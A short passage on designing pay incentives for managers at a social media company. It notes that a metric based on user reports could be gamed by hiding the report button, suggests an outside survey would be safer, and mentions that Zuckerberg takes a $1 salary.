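A narrower metric would be a stronger incentive but easier to game. If the bonus depended on how many users report a bad experience, a manager could earn it by making the report button harder to find, and few users finish a report anyway. A survey run by someone outside the company would be safer. Even then, pay can only influence people who depend on it. Zuckerberg, who made several of the decisions himself, takes a salary of $1 and no bonus.
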